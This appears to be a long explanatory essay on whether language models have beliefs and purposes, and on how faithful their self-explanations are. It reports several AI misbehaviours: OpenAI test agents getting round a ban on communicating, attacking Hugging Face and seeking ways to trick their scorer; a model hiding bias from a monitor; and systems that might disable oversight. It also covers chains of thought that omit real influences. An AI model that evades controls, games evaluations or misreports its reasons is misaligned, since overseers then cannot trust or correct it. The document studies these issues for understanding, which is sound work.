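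Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine the internals of language models as well as their behaviour. They argue that these models meet key conditions for representing the world set by several philosophical theories. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks many people will object that Dennett's test makes agency depend on the observer. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent, and he counts a system as controlling its actions only if its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. The party goal seems to pass this test too, though a chatbot with no lasting memory or written goals is a harder case.

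### Reasons for doubt

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, found that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may therefore be sincere both times. This makes it hard to say what the model believes in general, rather than just within one conversation.

Someone can change their mind and still have beliefs. If the customer tells Rosie that the £600 machine floods kitchens, she ought to stop recommending it. But if her view of the machine changed whenever the customer rephrased the same question, that would count against her having a belief about it.

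Another worry is that people ascribe minds too readily, as they did with Heider and Simmel's triangles and Weizenbaum's program. "Stochastic Parrots", as quoted in the computing magazine ACM Queue, describes people's tendency to "impute meaning where there is none". The quotation is about meaning, but the temptation to impute purposes is at least as strong. Language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so we should expect them to produce sentences like "I just want to help" whether or not anything wants to help. Such sentences are therefore weak evidence that something does.

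In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research into whether AI systems scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and had read human traits into their animals, and that research on scheming risked the same mistakes. The comparison shows why a striking transcript is not enough to establish that an AI system has a purpose. It doesn't show that AI systems have no purposes, just as the story of the plover and the soaked dog doesn't show that plovers have none.

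Some philosophers go further and question whether a model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider a milder view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, that a model passes on human writing as a photocopier does. They argue that even new sentences could inherit their meaning from the human originals, but that the view has trouble with cases where a model seems to refer to something new.

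These arguments don't settle whether a model has purposes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on the premise that models lack the relevant intentions, so their conclusion isn't independent evidence for that premise. A creature can also have purposes without meaning anything by words. If a plover can want a fox to leave, we should look for Rosie's purposes mainly in what she does when circumstances change.

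### Sixteen questions about one patient

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder published a test of whether rewording a question changes what a model seems to believe. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of case. Some cases were American patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Others came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. The rest were social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast.

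Each model received 500 cases of each kind and answered 16 questions about every case. Three questions were about how likely something was, such as the patient having kidney disease. The other 13 were about decisions, such as whether to order a test. Twelve of these came in matched sets of three, like the following.

- Order the test if the chance of disease is above one third.
- Decide as if missing a case were twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test.
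- Accept or refuse a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

If the chance of disease is z, the bet is worth 2z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive only if z is above one third. Weighing the two errors gives the same threshold. So someone who has one belief about the patient and cares only about the average result should answer all three questions the same way.

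Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number z for each case could account for all 16 answers. For the yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). They estimated α and β separately for each question, and required β to be positive so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Together α and β determine the cut-off at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply it switches. Suppose the cut-off is 20%. If β is 4, the model says yes about 4% of the time when z is 10% and about 90% of the time when z is 30%. If β is 1, those figures are 31% and 63%, so z tells us much less about what the model will do.

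Smolin and Wilder first estimated these quantities on one group of cases. Then, for each new case, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers for each case, or a more flexible formula, did not detectably improve the predictions.

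The belief also helped to predict answers of an unfamiliar kind. When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula without any of the bets, and without a whole subject such as Werewolf, they could still accurately predict the best models' bets in that subject. These results show that ascribing a belief can support good predictions well beyond the cases used to fit it. They count against the claim in Worden's draft paper *AI and World Models* (2026) that we can never extrapolate with confidence from a neural network's test results to new cases, though that claim may be right if confidence means a guarantee.

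Weaker models often gave different answers to the matched questions. For example, they tended to need a higher chance to bet than to make an equivalent decision. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, the answer to "how likely is it?" also had over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together. We would expect this if the stated probability and the decisions came from the same estimate, but it is hard to explain if each answer is a separate reaction to the wording.

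Smolin and Wilder also tested whether such beliefs belong to the network or to the instance. They had two models reason about a case five times, and after each piece of reasoning asked several times how likely the event was. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Evidence from one instance helped to predict another, but evidence from the same instance usually helped more. It seems that instances of one network start with much the same beliefs and can then reason their way to different ones.

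We learn much less about purposes from the experiment. In the matched questions, the experimenters told the model what to value, so its success shows that it can combine an estimate with a goal it is given. This doesn't show whether the model has goals when it isn't given any, or whether it keeps a goal through a long task.

A sceptic could also accept every prediction and deny that the models believe anything. A simple calculator that worked out a patient's risk and compared it with a cut-off would fit the formula perfectly. But the calculator couldn't also play Werewolf, and "belief" is a more useful description of the models than of the calculator because one method covers such varied cases. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the description is literally true, and warn that models may form and revise their estimates quite differently from people.

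### What training explains

We can also explain a model's behaviour by its training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, and a person or an automatic procedure scores each one. The training program then adjusts the network to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Rosie may recommend the £600 machine so confidently because confident recommendations received high scores.

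This is the kind of functional explanation that Garson's theory covers. Making one reply more likely makes the alternatives less likely, so the possible replies compete as nerve connections do in a growing brain. If Rosie's replies became more confident because confidence won high scores, then the function of that confidence is to win high scores. But Rosie needn't want high scores, just as the cuckoo chick needn't want less competition for food.

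Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor missed this. The model may have been planning to hide its bias, or it may only have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some people, without taking the monitor into account. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say we would need to investigate. The reward explains why the behaviour arose in either case.

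A trained system that pursues a goal may not pursue the one that training rewarded. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the program often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

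The training rewarded reaching the coin, so getting the coin was the function of the program's running and jumping. But the program behaved as if it were aiming for the end of the level. As long as the coin was at the end of the level, both goals required the same moves, so the reward did not favour either one.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris apply this kind of reasoning to more capable systems in their behavioral selection model. They treat an AI system's motives as products of selection, and ask which motives would lead it to act in ways that cause those motives to be kept. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several motives that could produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour after deployment.

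| What the system aims at | Why it does well in training | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| High scores, or influence after release, for their own sake | High scores are what it wants, or lead to what it wants | Find creative new ways to get them |
| Some other long-term goal, with influence as a means | It behaves as the training rewards so that it will still have influence later | Disable oversight or try to take power |
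| A collection of narrower things that used to earn high scores, such as flattering the user | Each of them earned high scores | Keep pursuing them, with little skill at unprecedented strategies |

All three kinds of system would cheat on a test if cheating raised their score, so we can't infer from the cheating which kind we have. The post admits that the model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives, which might matter more than selection. But whatever the model's details, if two motives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, we can't tell from the scores which one the system has.

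### What did OpenAI's agents want?

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is in practice to decide which motive explains an agent's behaviour. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on its language models could hack into software. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which the company had meant to prevent, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines, among other things, why the agents acted as they did.

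METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to their test. Part of the evidence is a classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, in which an agent could have several motives.

| Motive that the agent's reasoning expressed | Agents out of 100 |
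|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classification also identified each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

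What the agents already knew is perhaps better evidence. They had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't found its answer in the permitted way, and many were confident that their task couldn't be solved that way. Information about the scorer would be much more useful to such an agent than a stolen answer. The belief was false, since OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but the agents could still act on it, as Othello acted on his false belief that Desdemona was unfaithful.

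METR acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. It used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the classification and had no time to inspect the results closely. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The two leading motives are also hard to separate, because an agent might want records of other attempts for clues about the scorer. The classification also relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show why they acted.

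The obvious experiment would be to offer such agents a set of answers with no information about the scorer, and see whether they still attacked. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. A slightly similar case arose by chance, when one leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its test. After other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have stopped running.

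Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The instances wrote about the rest as peers, and at least one was reluctant to give up its remaining chances, so it seems better to treat each instance as having its own aims, including some concern for the others, than to treat the whole network as one agent. If the network is the agent, there may be no sacrifice, since one instance loses so that others can win. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the instances' concern for each other came from training in which agents had to collaborate, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

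Even if METR is right about the scorer, the agent wanted to understand it only as a means to something else. An agent might want this because it values a high score for its own sake, because a high score would help it gain influence later, or because training left it with a habit of looking for ways around tests. To tell these apart, we could give agents convincing evidence that nobody will record their scores or use them in training. An agent that cared only about its score should then lose interest in the scorer, while one acting from habit might keep looking for ways to trick it.

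## Testing the reasons a language model gives

METR's account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face relies mostly on what the agents wrote about their own motives. We can see more easily how far to trust such writing by starting with a smaller decision. Suppose a company sorting job applications gives a language model Daniel's CV and an advertisement for a warehouse manager, and asks whether to interview him. The model answers no. When the company asks why, the model replies that Daniel lacks experience.

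An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing or if it resembles what a person would say. It is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The model's explanation that Daniel lacks experience is plausible, because he has managed a warehouse for two years and the advertisement asks for five. But if the model rejected him only because of a gap in his employment, and would have done so even if he had ten years' experience, the explanation is unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also be shocking, for example if the model accurately reported that it had rejected Daniel because of his name.

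We can't test whether an explanation is faithful by asking whether it sounds reasonable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

Unlike Hannah's manager, the company can repeat the decision by showing the model the same CV with one line changed. It needs to do this many times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs and may react to a change as trivial as a missing comma.

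### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

A language model writes a little at a time, computing each new piece of text from everything already in the conversation. When the company asks the model why it rejected Daniel, the model produces its explanation by running again over his CV, the advertisement, the answer "no" and the new question. The explanation may draw on whatever caused the rejection, since the CV is still there and the model can also use results from its earlier computation. Or the model may start from the "no" and supply the kind of reason that employers usually give, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain themselves.

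Herrewijnen and colleagues think genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model explains its answers by the same process that produces them and has no information about that process. Even if they are right, a model could explain its answers faithfully without introspection. For example, if a model gives experience a lot of weight whenever it reads a CV, that tendency could both lead it to reject an inexperienced applicant and lead it to mention experience when it explains the decision afterwards.

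Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can be one of the causes of the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested for this by altering the reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the answer changed. If it didn't, they saw no strong reason to believe that the reasoning was faithful. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Lanham's team found that faithfulness measured this way increased as models grew to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and decreased in larger ones.

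The reasoning may be accurate even if spoiling it doesn't change the answer. A large model may be able to answer an easy question without writing anything down, and what it writes may still describe how it reaches the answer. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning is complete. Suppose Daniel's name makes the model focus on his short experience, and this reasoning then leads it to reject him. Spoiling the reasoning would change the answer, even though the reasoning doesn't mention his name.

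### Adding a cue

The best-known test looks for omissions of this kind by adding an influence that the experimenter controls.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor prefers it.
3. Pick out the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue favours.
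4. Check whether the model mentions the cue as a reason.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can leave out a cue that changed the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic extended the test to *reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length before answering. According to Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the cues these models had used appeared in their chains of thought in only a minority of cases.

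Eftekharizadeh used the same method on explanations given after the answer, with a cue sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. When asked why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of their explanations.

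This looks much like the behaviour of the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings and never mentioned position. In both cases, we have to distinguish missing a cause from inventing a consideration. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the cue test on these grounds in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They repeated the test with three small models and found that, when a cue changed the answer, the written reasoning omitted the cue at least 80% of the time. But any explanation in words has to leave out most of what happens in a network, so they argue that many of these explanations may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

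They support this by testing whether the reasoning affected the answer. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of the omission cases in many of their settings. They also found that reasoning that didn't mention the cue could still transmit part of the cue's influence on the answer. These results show that the reasoning affected the answers, but also confirm the worry about Daniel's name, since an influence can direct a chain of thought without appearing in it.

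Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. One model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts on nearly 90% of questions. We would expect about the same result, 89%, from a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its attempts. People usually read just one attempt, so they could still rarely see the professor mentioned. When the cue was in the formatting of the question, extra attempts hardly increased the chance that a model would mention it.

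If a model explains its answer by saying that metals conduct heat, the cue test can't show whether the model made up this reason, because the test changes only the cue, not the consideration cited.

### Unmentioned influences in hiring

Artificial cues are becoming less useful because they now influence the most capable models less often. We can instead look at ordinary features of the input that might affect a decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks. In one, seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, using 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

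A separate language model read a sample of the CVs and suggested features that might matter, such as the candidate's sex or knowledge of Spanish. For each feature, a program produced two versions of every CV, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila". If a feature has no effect, then when the decisions on the two versions differ, they should favour each version about equally often, so the researchers looked for features that shifted decisions in one direction. They counted a feature as unmentioned if the model being tested cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

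The unmentioned features in the hiring task shifted the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points. All the effects of sex favoured women, and all the effects of race favoured Black candidates. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points. Some of these effects may be due to chance, since about a third of those reported across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

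Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable problem, and its reasoning for the approval was that other evidence of creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. One such pair proves little, because the model's decision might have varied anyway. But across 2,500 applications, it approved the versions from religious minorities 3.7 percentage points more often.

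The debts can't explain why the model approved one application and rejected the other, since they were the same in both. They may still have been a reason for the rejection, because the model might have approved both applications if the applicant had owed nothing. Similarly, a difference of a few percentage points in how often a model interviews men and women doesn't show that Daniel's sex affected his rejection, let alone that his experience played no part in it.

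### Supplying what was missing

The company can test whether Daniel's experience mattered by changing his CV to show seven years' experience instead of two. If he lost the interview because he had only two years, the changed CV should do better.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons of this form. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, mostly films and people, each with a short profile. In one case, a model had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, another film among the options, on the grounds that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to the profile giving a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference, nor did adding either sentence to the profile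 of a film the model hadn't discussed.

The overall results were much less clear. The table shows how often the model switched to the rejected option after one addition but not the other.

| Models and number of options | Switched only after the missing fact | Switched only after the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
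| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 |

Only the first of these differences remained statistically significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of comparisons. The strongest result concerned the irrelevant sentence. With six options, 36 answers moved towards the edited option only when the sentence was in the profile of the option the model had rejected, and 9 only when it was in the profile of one the model hadn't mentioned. Perhaps the rejected option is usually a close second, so almost any change can shift the choice towards it. The company should therefore compare the effect of adding Daniel's extra experience with that of an equally long addition about something else, such as his hobbies.

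About a third of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were also false, because the fact reported as missing was in the profile. A false explanation can still be faithful, since an agent can act on a false belief, as Othello did. If the model overlooks the line on Daniel's CV about five years at another warehouse, it may really reject him for lack of experience.

### Can the explanation help us predict?

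So far we have tested one influence at a time. We can also test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in other cases. If the model's reason was that Daniel had too little experience, we would expect it to rate a similar candidate with a longer career more highly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

1. Give a model a case, such as a description of a patient who may have heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
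2. Choose a real case from the same data that differs in one or two features.
3. Show both cases and the first answer to another model, the predictor, and ask how the first model will answer the second case.
4. Ask the predictor again, this time showing it the explanation as well.
5. Put the second case to the first model and see which predictions were right.

If the predictor is right with probability A<sub>0</sub> without the explanation and A<sub>1</sub> with it, the score is

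(A<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>0</sub>)

The score is the predictor's gain in accuracy divided by its original error rate, so it is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produces. For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is one third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

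Any sensible explanation of the first answer might have helped as much as the model's own. Nisbett and Wilson raised this objection about people when they asked whether an outsider would have given the same reasons. To test it, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer.

| Family of models | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's explanation |
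|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

An outsider could therefore provide most of the benefit. But models' own explanations did slightly better in every family, even when the outsider was the stronger model. This is evidence that models have some information about their own standards that an outsider lacks, just as people choosing homes knew their own preferences better than observers did. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering and could consult afterwards. But such reasoning can't explain all of it, since the Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had the advantage.

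Some explanations made the predictions worse, and about 5 to 15%, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight on, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

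An explanation can also predict well and still name the wrong cause. Suppose the model rejected Daniel because he is 24, but gave "lack of experience" as its reason. Most people with more experience are also older, so that reason would correctly predict many of its other decisions. The cases in this study could differ in two features at once, so we can't always tell from a good score which one mattered. To separate age from experience, the company would have to test the model on older candidates with little experience.

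### Changing the model's own answer

We can also ask the model what would have changed its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge film reviews and the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Each model then tried to reverse its judgement by changing as little of the text as it could, and judged the new version. The edit counted as faithful if the model reversed its judgement.

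The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, over a range from about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, scores rose with size in two families of models that anyone can download, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Size may matter mainly until models reach a modest level of ability.

Success at this task is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because changing "dull" to "thrilling" in a review would probably reverse almost anyone's judgement of it, including the model's own. It would be stronger evidence if models could reverse their own judgements more reliably than those of other models, but the study didn't test this.

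In one version, the models first had to name the evidence for their judgement and then edit that evidence. Their edits more closely matched the evidence that people had marked as important, but reversed the judgement less often. The prompt therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

### Reports of inner states

Models can also report supposed states of their own, such as frustration. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested such reports by giving four leading models an impossible task. They had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they rated their distress from 1 to 7.

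The models could also use a tool described as clearing processing strain and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool did nothing, but the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points after using it. A neutrally worded tool for checking the system's status had less effect. The ratings fell just as much when the first tool kept its description but gave a neutral reply, so the models seem to have been responding mainly to the description.

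Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. If a model uses the soothing tool when its rating is unusually high, the next rating will tend to be lower anyway. Comparison with the neutral tool may not rule this out, because the model may use that tool at different moments. But over whole sessions, ratings also rose more slowly when the soothing tool was available, which suggests that the wording had an effect.

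It is less clear that the reports were unfaithful. Someone who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain and report this accurately. Szeider acknowledges that the description may likewise have changed some state in the models that their ratings then tracked. A clearer failure is that two of the four models still showed the effect when instructed to rate only their progress on the task and ignore any soothing language. They had made no progress, so their ratings were wrong by the standard in the instruction.

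### Looking inside

Suppose the company establishes that Daniel's name affects the model's decision, but the model's explanation doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh points out that the computation that produces the explanation may not use the name, or the name may influence the explanation without appearing in it, for example by making the model look harder for faults in Daniel's career. We can't tell from the transcript which is true.

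If we compared many transcripts in which the answer stayed the same and only the name on the CV changed, a consistent change in the explanations would show that they depend on the name somehow. But the model can read the name again when it generates an explanation, so this wouldn't show that the explanations draw on the same internal state that led to the rejection. To find that out, we have to examine the network.

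Suppose a model says that 12 × 12 is 144 and explains that it multiplied 12 by 10 and by 2, then added the results. Researchers might find that it had retrieved 144 directly, as people do once they have learned their times tables, and that disabling the parts of the network it uses for addition didn't change the answer. The explanation would then describe a correct method that the model hadn't used.

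In less clear-cut cases, we can easily mistake other things for evidence that an explanation uses a particular cause. Eftekharizadeh tried three methods, each with a control, on the questions with the expert's cue.

| Method | What looks like success | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off parts of the network while it explains its answer | A few parts account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Switch off other parts of the same kind, to see whether any important part would do |
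| Copy internal activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage | The explanation changes | Copy activity from a run in which the expert chose a different option |
| Find a pattern of activity that reveals which option the expert chose, then erase it | The explanation changes | Look for a pattern in the same way with the expert's choices scrambled, then erase that |

None of the methods clearly passed in the three main models. Copying activity changed the explanation by 0.194 on the scale used, but copying activity from a run with a different cue changed it by 0.189, so almost all of the change was due to the copying itself.

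The third method gave an even more misleading result in one model, Llama-3.2-3B. The expert's choice explained about 95% of the relevant variation in the network's activity, so the activity certainly contained information about the cue. Erasing the pattern also had a measurable effect on the explanation, but erasing the pattern from the scrambled data produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the explanation depended on the information about the cue.

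A fourth model passed one of the tests, but in that test the edit to the cue pattern was roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which might be why it had more effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has yet established that these explanations use the cue. They may use it by a route that the experiments didn't examine.

To show that the model's explanation draws on what led it to reject Daniel, researchers would first have to find an internal state that represents his experience and helped cause the answer. They would then have to change that state while the model explains itself, keeping the answer fixed. If the explanation changed as they predicted, and much more than it did after unrelated edits of the same size, this would be good evidence.

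### Training models to explain themselves

If we can measure faithfulness, we may be able to train for it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted single words into questions and recorded which ones changed a model's answer. For example, a question might ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding "secretly" might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit".

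They trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, by two methods. In the first, a model learned to say yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed its answer. It became fairly good at detecting this influence but still failed to mention such words in its explanations.

The second method used reinforcement learning. A model received a reward if its explanation mentioned a word that had changed its answer, or left out a word that hadn't. The researchers balanced the two kinds of case so that a model couldn't increase its reward by mentioning every word or none. The correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 and 0.40 in Qwen 3. If the two kinds of mistake were equally common, a model with a correlation of 0.54 would get about 77% of cases right.

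The improvement carried over to other sets of questions but much less to other kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama's correlation was only 0.18 for cues such as a teacher's opinion, and Qwen showed no transfer to such cues. Training on opinions didn't help either model with inserted words. The models seem to have learned mostly to detect one kind of influence, though Llama's small gain suggests it also learned something more general.

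These results need some caution because the researchers identified influential words by testing each model before training. Training may have changed the model's answers, so a word it learned to mention might no longer affect them. The paper also reports that, in each model, the two training methods had identical scores on opinion cues to three decimal places. This would be a remarkable coincidence, so those figures need checking.

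A company could use this kind of training to make its hiring model mention candidates' names whenever the names affect its decisions, but it couldn't assume that the model would also mention ages or schools when those did.

### Daniel's experience

"Lack of experience" is a good explanation to test because it implies that more experience would have got Daniel an interview. The company can make the following changes to his CV, repeating each test enough times to rule out chance.

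| What the company does | What the model does | What the company may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Adds five years of relevant experience | Offers an interview, but doesn't when the addition is about his hobbies | His lack of experience made a difference |
| Adds five years of relevant experience | Offers an interview, and also does so when the addition is about his hobbies | He was close to getting an interview, but it is unclear whether experience mattered |
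| Adds five years of relevant experience | Still rejects him | Experience didn't matter, or something else was enough to reject him |
| Changes "Daniel" to "Danielle" | Offers an interview, without citing the name or the candidate's sex | The explanation omitted an influence, though experience may also have mattered |
| Changes "Daniel" to "Danielle" | Still rejects the candidate | This change of name isn't enough to get an interview, but other features may still have influenced the decision |

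The company might also test the model's explanation for rejecting Daniel on other applicants. If the explanation helps people predict whom else the model will reject, and helps more than a different model's explanation does, it probably contains some information about this model's standards. But it may not show what mattered in Daniel's case.

Suppose that adding five years' experience gets Daniel an interview, and so does changing his name to Danielle. Both results can be genuine if the model requires seven years' experience from a man but only two from a woman. In that case, it rejected Daniel for lack of experience, which is the reason it gave, but would have interviewed a woman with the same career. The company can truthfully tell him that more experience would have got him an interview, but not that lack of experience was the only reason he was rejected.
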